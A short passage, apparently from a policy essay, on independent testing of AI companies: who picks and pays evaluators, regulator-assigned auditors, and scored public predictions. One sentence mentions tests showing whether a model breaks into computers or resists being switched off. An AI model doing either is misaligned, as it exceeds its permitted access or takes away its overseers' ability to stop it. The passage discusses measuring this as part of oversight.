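Independent testing could replace some of the trust. Anthropic's draft lets companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. But if a company can choose its evaluator, it can replace a strict one the following year. It would be safer for a regulator to assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large developers. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger version in which government auditors would test the products.

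Tests can show whether a model breaks into computers or resists being switched off, but not what a much more capable system would do if someone built it. For future systems, companies and their critics could publish dated predictions of what AI will be able to do and which safeguards will fail, and let outsiders score them.
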